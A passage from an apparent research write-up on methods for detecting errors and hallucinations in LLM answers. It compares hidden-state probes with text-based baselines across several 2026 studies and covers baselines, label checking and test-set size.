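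Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, come close to this design. Their baseline combines the answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and signals from token probabilities and repeated samples. They tested it on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to supply the official identifier of a weakness or attack technique, and an error meant giving an identifier that didn't exist. The other used multiple-choice questions. The AUROCs were:

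| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On the task with invented identifiers, a hidden-state classifier had a high AUROC but added almost nothing. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, which left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

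The gains on multiple-choice questions were larger, but they depended on the baseline. At first, the baseline included only the text of the option Llama chose. Adding the explanation Llama wrote with its choice raised the baseline to 0.769, and the hidden states then added 0.039 instead of 0.060. Leaving out easily available text can therefore make hidden states appear to add information that a reader could already get from the text.

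The comparison also needs a classifier that is given only the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that mixes easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ended. A probe could score well on this test just by detecting mentions of 2025. Adding questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong fixes this.

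An outside model should also read the same text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used probes on four outside models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters, to detect unsupported claims in answers based on supplied documents. The AUROCs were 0.879 to 0.894. When the researchers instead asked a 3-billion-parameter model for a verdict, it almost never answered Yes, much like the Qwen3 model that never answered NO. But its ranking was also below chance on one task, at 0.421, so changing the cut-off would not have been enough there.

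People should check a sample of the labels for each kind of answer, because labeling accuracy can vary between them. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) graded factual answers by checking whether the response contained the reference answer. This rule was right more than 95% of the time in English, but only a little over 88% on average in other languages. The detectors' performance fell less across languages than the models' accuracy did, but some of the remaining difference between languages could come from labeling errors.

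Measuring a small gain requires a large test set. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which groups of physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. A probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher than an entropy-based classifier's, but with 135 groups of questions, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. Adding hidden states to a combined baseline raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for that gain also included zero. Detecting an advantage of 0.008, like the one in the largest Qwen3 model, would require a much larger test set.
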